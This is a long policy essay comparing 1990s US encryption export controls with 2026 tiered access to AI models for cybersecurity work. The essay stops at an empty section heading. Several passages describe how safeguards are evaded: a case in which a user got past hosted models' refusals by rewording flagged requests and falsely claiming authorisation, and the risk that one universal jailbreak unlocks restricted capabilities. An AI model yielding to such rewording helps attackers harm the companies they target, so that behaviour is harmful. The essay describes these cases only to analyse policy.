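# Lessons from the Crypto Wars for tiered access to unrestricted AI models

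## Encryption controls then and AI access tiers now

The Crypto Wars were a dispute in the United States, at its height in the 1990s, over how far the government should limit strong encryption, meaning encryption whose keys are too long for anyone to find by trying them all. Intelligence and police agencies wanted to keep strong encryption from some users, or at least to keep a way to bypass it. Banks, software companies and civil liberties groups wanted it sold freely. In 2026 a similar argument began about AI. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI now offer versions of their strongest models that have fewer safeguards, but only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. In June the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Commentators often treat the older dispute as a precedent for the newer one. How good a precedent it is depends on what the controls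 restricted in each case.

### Keys and key length

Encryption uses a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can make it readable again. The key is a number, stored as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares a good cipher to a well-made combination lock on a safe, where a burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another. A cipher is strong if it offers no shortcut and has too many keys to try. The public argument of the 1990s was largely about key length because anyone can count the keys, whereas nobody can be certain from inspecting a cipher that it has no shortcut.

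Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is only 40 per cent longer but has 65,536 times as many. Going from 56 bits to 128 multiplies the number again by nearly 5 × 10^21. The table gives the average search times that Blaze and colleagues calculated for late-1995 hardware. Its last row extends their figures at the same rate.

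| Key length | Possible keys | Search with $10,000 of programmable chips | Search with $10 million of custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | a year and a half | 6 minutes |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 7 × 10^21 years | 5 × 10^16 years |

US rules generally limited mass-market software for export to 40-bit keys. A $400 card in an ordinary PC could find such a key in about five hours. Two students in Paris had already found one used by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took them a few days, at no cost, using idle time on their school's computers. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's own cipher for sensitive but unclassified information, used a 56-bit key, which would stop a casual intruder but not a large company or a foreign intelligence service.

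IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) disclosed that the seven experts behind these estimates had been hired by the Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members stood to gain from looser export rules. Their forecast for DES still held up reasonably well. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, a page of technical documentation. The machine happened to find the key after trying about a quarter of the possibilities; an average search at that speed would have taken four and a half days. For a budget of $300,000, the experts had predicted 19 days with off-the-shelf chips and three hours with custom ones, so the real machine's speed was between the two predictions. Six months later an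 improved version needed about 22 hours.

Cost does not explain why anyone sold 40-bit products. Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, and Blaze and colleagues saw no practical or economic reason to build systems with several grades of protection. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years. Companies shipped export-grade encryption because the rules required it. (All these lengths refer to symmetric ciphers, in which the same key locks and unlocks. Public-key ciphers, which use one key to lock and another to unlock, need keys ten or more times as long for the same security, so their larger numbers are not comparable.)

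### Who wanted limits, and who wanted encryption

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the question. The resulting report by a committee of 16, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), explains why both intelligence agencies and police were concerned about strong encryption. US policy had long aimed to protect American military and diplomatic messages while denying foreign adversaries the same protection. Intelligence agencies intercepted foreign governments' communications, and they would lose a great deal of intelligence if those governments could buy unbreakable encryption on the open market. Police in the United States could tap a telephone line or seize a disk with a court order, but they would be unable to understand what they obtained if the suspect had used strong encryption.

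The other side included people with ordinary secrets to protect. Banks moved millions or billions of dollars in electronic transfers. Companies sent plans and prices overseas, and the committee quoted a warning from US counterintelligence officials that foreign services were collecting faxes through government-owned telephone companies. Private citizens disliked how easily others could listen to their mobile and cordless phone calls. Civil liberties groups were also concerned about state power. The committee expected a ban on encryption that lacked government access to face constitutional objections, especially on free speech grounds. *Confronting a Crisis*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, criticized officials for using Cold War rules to equate exporting encryption with selling munitions.

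The National Research Council committee thought it misleading to frame the encryption debate as privacy against security, because encryption that protects trade secrets also prevents crime, and encryption that protects the banking system or the power grid also serves national security. Similarly, an AI model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. The committee concluded that the advantages of wide use of encryption outweighed the harm to investigations and intelligence. It still wanted export controls relaxed gradually rather than abolished, partly to "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

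### Export limits and key escrow

The US government used two instruments in the 1990s, and arguments about AI often run them together.

Export limits determined who could obtain strong encryption. The State Department licensed encryption products as munitions. Companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but they needed case-by-case approval for longer keys. Officials had approved 56-bit DES for certain financial uses, for instance. The limits did not apply to Americans buying American products at home, but companies that wanted to sell the same version everywhere had a reason to weaken what they sold domestically too.

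Key escrow let anyone use strong encryption but gave the state a way to read what they encrypted. A third party would hold a copy of the user's key, or parts of it, and release it to the authorities when the law allowed. The government promoted this as a voluntary scheme from 1993, starting with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Escrowed products protected users against thieves and foreign spies, but users had to trust whoever held the keys.

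Export limits and key escrow can fail in different ways. An export limit stops working when the people it shuts out can get an equal product elsewhere, or a copy of the restricted one. Escrow stops working when users choose products without it, and it does harm if the wrong person gets the stored keys. Evidence that one failed is therefore weak evidence about the other. The government also tried to combine them by proposing to relax the export rules for certain products if the keys were "properly escrowed". The National Research Council committee suggested quick approval for exports of strong products to a list of approved companies, provided that those companies would hand over decrypted information on a lawful request. Of the policies and proposals of the 1990s, that list looks most like the access tiers AI companies now run.

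### Weights, hosted models and classifiers

An AI model consists of its weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers that are fixed during training and determine how the model responds to a user. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement. They can also train it further, including to stop refusing dangerous requests. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published that file, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

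The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the provider controls, so the provider can log users' requests, block some of them, change the model overnight or withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user, as Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers were due to have Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A vendor of encryption software in 1995 could not have withdrawn its product this way, because a program on a customer's disk kept working whatever its maker or the government decided. The encryption of the Crypto Wars was therefore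 much more like an open-weight model than a hosted one, which weakens the comparison with access tiers. The comparison would be somewhat stronger if open-weight models caught up. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which opened the company's first programme for vetted security workers, already assumed that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

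Providers restrict hosted models in layers. They train the model to decline clearly malicious requests, and they add safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When the classifiers on Fable 5 flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker Anthropic model answered instead and the user received a notice. The classifiers also covered distillation attempts, in which someone trains a rival model on Fable's answers. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered the classifiers.

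A classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look the same. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from the owner of the code or from someone who has stolen it. Anthropic knowingly blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. The margin is partly meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks, the unusual prompts that get past safeguards, because a prompt that gets only slightly past them reaches material that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. Most of the people affected by the margin are legitimate security workers, whose routine work resembles an attack.

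### Access tiers, and what "unrestricted" means

Companies have responded to that problem with access tiers, which are levels of permission that determine which models, or which of a model's abilities, a user may reach. Anthropic started in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and soon added places for about 150 more, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Anthropic now has three tiers for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opens the lowest to individuals who prove their identity. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owners' permission, and the highest is for those that test power grids, flight systems and similar systems. OpenAI added tiers named Blue and Red in August, according to TechRadar's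 *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

Anthropic and OpenAI give vetted users different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes Fable and Mythos as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards, so users admitted to Mythos get fewer blocks but not a more intelligent model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber specifically for security research and offered it to a small number of approved customers at its release in November, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*.

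Even "unrestricted" models therefore keep some restrictions. When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners but kept the biology and chemistry ones, and it planned to do the reverse for selected biologists. Even the highest security tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic warns approved users that classifiers may still block some permitted work. OpenAI likewise forbids trusted users to steal data, to create or deploy malware, or to test systems without authorisation.

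Export-grade encryption, with its 40-bit key, was weak for every message a user sent, whereas the public version of such a model can match the restricted one in most sessions. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the more than 95 per cent of sessions where no classifier was triggered. Most people outside the tiers therefore lose almost nothing, but security workers outside them lose a great deal, because the public models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

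Access tiers resemble export limits because both sort people. They also somewhat resemble key escrow, since the user has the strong version but someone else can read the traffic. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page states that, by default, the company keeps 30 days of exchanges between a Mythos user and the model so that it can look for misuse.

### Timeline

Encryption, 1991 to 2000:

- **1991:** Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, releases PGP, a free program for strong encryption of e-mail.
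- **1993:** The Clinton administration begins to promote key escrow with the Clipper chip.
- **1995:** Two students in Paris recover a 40-bit Netscape key in a few days.
- **January 1996:** Blaze and colleagues call 40-bit keys virtually worthless and recommend 90 bits for new systems.
- **May 1996:** The National Research Council committee advises the government to relax export controls and not to push escrow aggressively.
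- **November 1996:** President Clinton orders the transfer of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department.
- **July 1998:** The Electronic Frontier Foundation breaks 56-bit DES in 56 hours.
- **January 2000:** The Commerce Department allows the export of retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review.

AI access, February to November 2026:

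- **5 February:** OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **April:** Anthropic starts Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos Preview.
- **2 June:** The White House issues an executive order on advanced AI innovation and security.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- **12 June:** The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone.
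- **26 June:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** The government lifts the export controls; Fable 5 returns on 1 July.
- **11 August:** TechRadar reports OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers and a new restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- **1 September:** Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.
- **6 October:** Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers.
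- **5 November:** OpenAI introduces GPT-6 Cyber.
- **9 November:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations.

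## Four readings of the encryption record

By 2000 American companies could export retail encryption of any strength, and strong encryption is now routine in banking, shopping and messaging. People who cite the Crypto Wars in arguments about AI rarely dispute that outcome, but they disagree about what it teaches. Some conclude that no government can keep a digital technology from its rivals for long. Others think that controls can gain valuable time. Some writers doubt that encryption is much of a guide to AI, while civil libertarians and several lawyers criticize how officials made their decisions.

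### Denial fails

A blunt statement of this view appears in Corgea's *the crypto wars are back this time over ai models*, on the blog of a company that sells security software. The mathematics of encryption is public, so a determined adversary will build or buy it whatever the law says, and a ban mainly handicaps the companies that comply. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Software and technical knowledge cost almost nothing to copy, and one country's export law cannot reach products made elsewhere.
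2. People whom that country refuses will therefore soon have something about as good.
3. Dangerous users will take that route, while law-abiding vendors and customers obey the restriction and bear its costs.
4. A restriction that burdens the law-abiding and barely slows the dangerous does more harm than good.

Conclusion: governments should not try to deny people strong encryption or strong AI models.

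Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, illustrates the discussion of encryption with a T-shirt. The shirt arrived in Sri Lanka about 25 years ago with a CD of OpenBSD, a free operating system, and had the complete source code of a strong cipher printed on the back. The code came from Germany. If someone had written the same code in the United States, US law would have classed it as a weapon. Weeraman argues that because strong encryption was already available abroad, the US controls restricted only American vendors and their overseas customers.

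A hosted AI model is much harder to copy than encryption code that fits on a T-shirt, so people who apply this argument to AI rely much less on copying and much more on rivals catching up. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, describes one way this happens. A model's usefulness depends partly on its harness, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and controls how the model is used. Once Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do, open-source programmers built harnesses that got similar results from other models, without needing a data centre. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

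Restriction may also speed rivals up. Graylin, a technology fellow at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, make this case in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). They think that US limits on chip exports pushed China to build cheaper, open models and give them away, and that sudden limits on models teach foreign governments not to depend on American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The two percentages measure slightly different things, and low prices might explain much of the rise even without export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say only that denial "may" have accelerated the loss of the American lead.

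The harm to law-abiding people is better documented. Katie Moussouris, who has advised the Commerce Department on export controls, gives an example in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report software flaws and respond to attacks. Moussouris spent years helping to negotiate exemptions for them. She expects limits on AI models to hurt defenders in the same way without hindering attackers.

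It is hard to defend the claim that restricted models offer nothing extra. Uren, who is about as pessimistic as anyone, concedes that attackers cannot yet tell an open-weight model to run a whole hacking campaign unaided, and that experts get the most out of such models. Restricted models therefore still offer something extra, at least to less skilled attackers. The argument depends on how soon rivals catch up and how close their "about as good" models are to the restricted ones. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the end of the June order after less than three weeks as a sign that it was hard to sustain while comparable models were available. But he also reports that the government lifted it once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards, which is just as consistent with a short restriction having worked as a bargaining tool.

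### Delay works

Advocates of delay can accept that encryption eventually spread, because their case doesn't depend on preventing it. After asking senior officials what the export controls were for, the National Research Council committee identified two main purposes, the first of which was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world. The committee doubted how far this could go, but advocates of delay could agree with all of its criticism. In a statement presenting its report, which Gillogly (1996) circulated on a mailing list, the committee said that US policy "can at most delay encryption's spread" and that wide private use was inevitable. It urged the government to help police and intelligence agencies develop new technical abilities for that future.

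Their argument needs four premises:

1. A restriction can slow the spread of a dangerous capability even when it cannot stop it.
2. The people who will have to cope with that capability can use the time to prepare.
3. They will in fact do so.
4. Their preparation is worth more than what legitimate users lose by waiting.

Conclusion: governments or companies should restrict the capability for a while and let defenders have it first.

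Anthropic and OpenAI run their access tiers on roughly this reasoning. OpenAI expected other models with strong hacking skills to spread soon, so its restrictions could only give defenders a head start. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a similar strategy for Google DeepMind, which would limit models with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and meanwhile use AI to harden society's defences, for example by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. The hardening is meant to limit the harm even if an attacker gets a dangerous model.

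In one respect, the case for delay is stronger for AI than it was for encryption. In the 1990s, a delay mostly let the agencies keep reading messages while it lasted. They could look for other methods in the meantime, but nothing they read in 1995 made a strong cipher easier to break in 2005. With AI, a delay gives companies time to find and repair flaws in their software, and a repaired flaw is closed to every later attacker, including one with a better model.

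In *The future of cryptography*, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning (1996) wanted governments to go beyond delay and redirect encryption towards key escrow. She thought most people would hate to live under "crypto-anarchy", the society some enthusiasts looked forward to, in which unbreakable encryption puts communications and payments beyond the reach of any government. She compared encryption that no court order can open to a car without brakes or a licence plate, and she denied that its triumph was inevitable. Governments would let companies export strong products that included escrow, which would give companies a reason to build it in, since they could then sell a single strong product at home and abroad.

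Yet Denning conceded that export controls had little effect on free encryption programs, because anyone could post them from a country without controls. Her two claims are consistent if the controls worked mainly on the products that companies sold. A person who cared enough could download a strong program, but most people use whatever comes with their computer. *It Came From Planet Clipper* supports this, since Froomkin thought export control probably slowed the spread of strong encryption even within the United States. Such a delay would have helped the police with ordinary suspects but done little against a foreign intelligence service, which could write its own software.

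Schneier accepts that a ban on a model can delay the problem for a short while. He doubts that anyone will use the time, because the response he has in mind is worldwide and no institution exists to organise it. Patching software requires far less coordination, and he notes that organisations with early access to Mythos did fix many flaws in their own programs. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Stimson Center, warns that a focus on keeping advanced models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from patching and resilience, the work that a delay is supposed to allow.

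### The comparison misleads

Both arguments so far treat the encryption controls as evidence about AI. A sceptic can reply:

1. A past failure is a guide to a new policy only if its causes are present again.
2. Encryption controls failed because anyone with a copy of a program could run it unobserved for as long as they liked. The provider of a hosted model can watch how people use it and can withdraw it.
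3. Encryption controls were unjust because they left people less able to protect themselves. An AI system that breaks into computers endangers people other than its user.

Conclusion: the failure of the encryption controls gives us little reason to expect limits on AI models to fail, or to condemn them.

Corgea scorns the old controls but accepts that a hosted model, unlike public mathematics, has a chokepoint where someone can enforce a rule. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that Anthropic's 30-day data retention covers Fable as well as Mythos. No vendor of encryption software could have kept such a record of what its customers did with the program. Hosting loses this advantage if someone steals the model's weights.

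Encryption differs morally from a system that finds and exploits software flaws in how each new user affects other people. In *Why I Wrote PGP* (Zimmermann, 1991), Phil Zimmermann compared unencrypted e-mail to a postcard and encryption to an envelope. He hoped that everyone would use encryption, innocent or not, because then no one would attract suspicion by using it. Each new user of encryption therefore makes the others slightly safer. A new user of a system that exploits software flaws may be an attacker, so wider access makes people safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

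Encryption can still contribute to serious harm. Investigators whom Denning interviewed in 1995 had run into encrypted files or messages in cases of child pornography, espionage, murder and terrorism. Froomkin pointed out that an encrypted message used to stand out, but important ones could now get lost among the rest of the encrypted traffic. This is Zimmermann's safety in numbers from an eavesdropper's point of view. In Denning's cases, though, the encryption hid a crime or the evidence of one, and the criminal had to commit it by other means. An AI model that writes a working attack carries out part of the crime itself, although the same model can also repair the flaw it would have attacked, so the difference is one of degree. A hacking tool can do damage directly, and whether it protects anyone depends on who uses it, while encryption mostly protects its user and sometimes shelters people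 who hurt others. That seems a good reason to judge limits on the two by different standards, but it doesn't affect whether either kind of limit can be enforced.

Several writers argue that AI is harder to control than encryption. In 1995 an export official could check whether a product was legal by counting the bits in its key, but checking a request to an AI model requires knowing who sent it and why. Uren cites a case investigated by the security firm OALABS Research, in which a young man in Ethiopia used two hosted models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten violations of their usage policies. He reworded those requests, insisted that he had authorisation, and carried on. The providers of both models could in principle have read everything he typed, but that was of little use without a way to tell what he was doing. Identity checks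 might have helped more, since he had left his CV, with his full name, on the machine he was attacking from.

A vendor in the 1990s could shorten a key to 40 bits without making the rest of the product worse, but Moussouris argues that nobody can remove a model's ability to find dangerous flaws without making it worse at repairing them. Tiers that share one model, as Fable and Mythos do, have a further weak point. James Wilson of the security publication Risky Business, quoted in Lawfare, observed that one jailbreak that worked on everything would give all of Fable's customers the abilities of Mythos. According to Anthropic, British government testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for such a jailbreak without finding one.

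Export law also fits hosted models poorly. Its rules were developed for things that cross a border, and a hosted model's weights never leave the server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that US export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some remote use. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, places the June order among export controls on intangible goods such as software and data, which have done far worse than controls on physical goods. That history is a reason to doubt controls on weights, but it is less relevant to a service that the company can switch off.

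### The fault lies in who decides

Critics of the last kind might accept a restriction that worked perfectly well in technical terms. Their objection is to power that nobody can check:

1. A limit on who may use a powerful technology harms some people and benefits others, often including whoever imposes it.
2. If the decision-maker keeps the reasons secret, follows no stated standard or stands to gain, outsiders cannot tell a necessary limit from a convenient one.
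3. When nobody can challenge a mistaken or self-serving limit, it tends to persist.

Whatever the technical case for a limit, it should stand only if it is based on public rules, set by someone who must answer for it, and open to challenge.

Secrecy was a constant grievance in the 1990s because much of the government's case rested on what intelligence agencies knew. *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, highlighted a National Research Council committee's conclusion that classified information was not relevant to the policy debate. If the public could judge the policy without that information, officials could no longer win the argument by appealing to it. Richman (2026), in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast*, recalls how a graduate student, a junior lawyer and the young Electronic Frontier Foundation sued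 a government that treated encryption like a weapon.

Rozenshtein makes a similar complaint about AI. He thinks the government had a plausible legal framework for the June order, and he does not reject licensing frontier models. But he is troubled by a "standardless export letter" that rested on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts, issued while Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. He wants Congress to set standards and a process. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recalls that two days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for mandatory testing of models by qualified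 third parties and for the government to be able to block dangerous releases, provided there were protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Companies are open to the same criticism. Anthropic both sells Mythos and decides which organisations may use it. Schneier called its original announcement that the model was too dangerous for general release "obviously self-serving", since few outsiders could check the claim. The Stimson Center fears that export controls and restricted releases will together concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

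Better procedures would satisfy only some of these critics. Rozenshtein could presumably accept a licensing law with clear standards. Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation took a harder line on the Clipper chip. In *A Chip Over My Shoulder*, Godwin (1994) thought it unclear whether the government's fears about wiretapping were justified, but he opposed the chip either way. He began with Orson Welles's line that a policeman's job is easy only in a police state. Someone who thinks people are entitled to keep secrets from the state would see little improvement in a fair hearing before they lose that right.

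### Which readings fit together

Proponents of both the "denial fails" and "delay works" readings expect the capability to spread. Schneier more or less combines the two readings, as did the National Research Council committee. They conflict only over how long the delay lasts and what defenders can do with it. Moussouris's claim that controls do nothing to impede attackers rules out any delay, while Uren's narrower claim that governments cannot win in the long run allows for some.

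"The comparison misleads" fits best with "delay works", because it removes the best-known example of failed controls. But it does not prove that AI controls succeed. Someone can reject the encryption precedent and still think that denial fails because of what Chinese laboratories have done since the chip controls began. And if encryption is no guide to AI, people who believe in delay cannot cite any time gained by the old export rules as evidence that access tiers will gain more.

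Concern about who decides is compatible with each of the other readings. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose export controls on deployed models but favour firmer regulation of AI at home, and they observe that China's reviews of models before release have not stopped its AI industry. Amodei wants strong government powers under clear rules. This concern does conflict with the view that a good enough result excuses an arbitrary decision, which is easiest to believe in an emergency.

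### The points in dispute

The disagreements about fact are these:

1. *How much the export limits slowed strong encryption, and for whom.* They may have held back ordinary users for years and determined ones hardly at all.
2. *Whether a provider can keep a hosted model to the people it has vetted.* Jailbreaks, borrowed accounts and stolen weights are all ways around the checks.
3. *How soon rivals reach the same capability.* Graylin and Rosenwasser would add that restriction itself may shorten the wait.
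4. *What defenders do with the time.* A head start for a few hundred organisations helps everyone who uses their software, but it does not help a small company that maintains its own.
5. *What the restriction costs the people it shuts out.* That includes anyone left with a deliberately weakened product.
6. *Whether controls end when their purpose does.* The case for delay assumes that they will, while people who distrust the decision-makers expect them to linger.

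No amount of evidence on those points would settle the moral disagreements:

1. *How far a government may burden innocent people to hinder a dangerous few.* Denning and Godwin could agree on every fact about wiretaps and still part here.
2. *Whether a claim to protect oneself extends to tools that can hurt others.* Zimmermann's envelope harms nobody when he seals it. A security researcher who wants an unrestricted model is asking to be trusted with something more dangerous.
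3. *Whose safety counts.* The old export rules left foreign customers with weaker protection, and the June order applied to foreign nationals as such. Weeraman, writing from the receiving end of both, has reason to weigh their interests more heavily than a US official would.
4. *Whether a private company needs the same justification as a government.* A business may ordinarily choose its customers. That freedom is harder to defend when the product is one that hospitals and power companies need to find their own weaknesses before an attacker does.

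## Did export limits keep strong encryption from spreading?

US export limits did not keep strong encryption out of reach abroad, where anyone who went looking for it could get it from 1991 at the latest. But the limits were part of the reason most people had weak encryption or none for most of the 1990s.

### How a company got permission

Two departments ran US export controls, each with its own list. The State Department's Munitions List covered weapons and included encryption. The Commerce Department's list covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and companies much preferred to have their products on it. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its committee's report, compares the two. The State Department had no deadline for deciding an application, could refuse on grounds as general as the national interest, and could ignore foreign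 availability, meaning whether equivalent products were available abroad. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds to refuse, and was required by law to consider foreign availability.

In about 1995, a company with a new encryption product would typically go through these steps:

1. It discussed the design with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The NSA said that decisions took a few weeks, but it counted only from the formal application. Companies counted the talks as well.
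2. It asked the State Department to rule on which list the product belonged to, a procedure called commodity jurisdiction.
3. If the product was mass-market software with 40-bit keys and one of two approved ciphers, the company could take a fast route. The State Department sent it a sample text and a random key. The company encrypted the sample with its product and returned the result, and a correct answer moved the product to the Commerce list automatically. Officials did not review it again.
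4. If the product was stronger, it generally stayed on the Munitions List. The company then needed approval for the buyers and uses it proposed, and it had to write limits on resale into the sales contract. Banks and some other favoured buyers had easier terms.

The fast route began with a deal in 1992. The parties were the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software that owned both approved ciphers, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). The National Research Council committee found no technical reason for choosing 40 bits and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

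A company might have tried to avoid the limit by exporting a program without encryption but with an interface that let foreign customers add their own. The State Department and the NSA claimed control over such products too, although the regulations did not mention them. This affected how companies designed software. One large vendor told the committee that it was reluctant to build its programs from separate modules, because a skilled user might find where the encryption connected to the rest of the program and replace it with something stronger.

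The licensing system restrained companies that had a product to sell and a business to lose, but it was much less effective against an individual who gave a program away.

### PGP leaves the country

Phil Zimmermann finished the first version of PGP, his free program for encrypting e-mail, in June 1991 and sent it to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet service for political activists that was accessible worldwide. The other put it on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and marked it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann (2001) admits in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it was only advisory and had little effect. Volunteers in several countries then adapted and translated the program, and by September 1992 they had a second version in about ten foreign languages.

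US Customs took an interest soon afterwards. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann from 1993, according to The Independent, but never charged him. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reported that they dropped the case in January 1996 without giving reasons and warned people not to infer anything about policy. The decision therefore left it unclear whether putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. The National Research Council committee looked for official guidance and found only a 1994 letter from the State Department to a law firm. The letter seemed to allow encryption software on an American server if the server admitted only users in the United States and Canada. It also seemed to allow an alternative, which was to keep the file in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and post the current name beside a notice that the software was for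 those two countries only.

Zimmermann, who is not a neutral witness, believes that the investigation made PGP more popular. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021), he also recalls a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the NSA. Morris told him that the agency had worried especially about the source code, the human-readable form of the program, because it would show many other people how to write such software. If so, prosecuting Zimmermann could have done little about the agency's main concern, because the code had been public since 1991.

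### A book could leave, a disk could not

Encryption code could legally leave the country in print. In February 1994 Phil Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department to rule on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that ends with the source code of several ciphers. The department replied in less than three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department called it a "defense article", the legal term for something on the Munitions List. Karn lost two appeals within the department and sued.

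In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected Karn's case. Congress had barred judges from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List, so only his constitutional claims remained. On free speech, Judge Charles Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the Constitution protected source code, but he still upheld the restriction. The government wanted to keep foreign targets from using Karn's disk of source code to hide their messages and did not object to any idea in the code, so the restriction had to pass only a fairly lenient test.

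Karn also argued that it made no sense to treat the disk and the book differently. Richey thought the distinction was rational because Karn conceded that encrypting anything from the printed code took more time and effort. Karn also pointed out that people abroad could already get the ciphers from the book and the internet. Richey declined to weigh this because he held that it was for the President to judge, as a matter of foreign policy, whether the spread of encryption harmed the United States. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, and two other challengers, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, took up the free speech argument.

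On Richey's reasoning, the rule had a purpose if it slowed copying. One test was PGP, whose source code MIT Press had published as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, told a mailing list that international booksellers did not seem to take any notice (*new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann, 1995). By September 1995 he was rebuilding the program from the book.

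A bigger project followed in 1997, when activists bought the printed source code of PGP 5 in the United States and took it to Norway to scan. It filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, according to *Publish and be scanned* in The Irish Times. More than 70 people from across Europe worked on the project for over 1,000 hours (Financial Cryptography, 2008). Antonomasia (1997), in *text formatting in literary works*, counted about 80 volunteer proofreaders and reported in mid-August that the program worked. The books had come out in mid-June, so the export rule delayed a legal foreign version by about two months.

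An illegally exported copy of PGP 5 was available abroad before the legal one was ready. MIT offered the program on a web page that tried to block downloads from other countries, but The Irish Times found a copy on a server in the Netherlands while volunteers were still scanning the printed source code. They were scanning it so that people outside the United States could have a copy whose origins were legal.

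### What foreign companies sold

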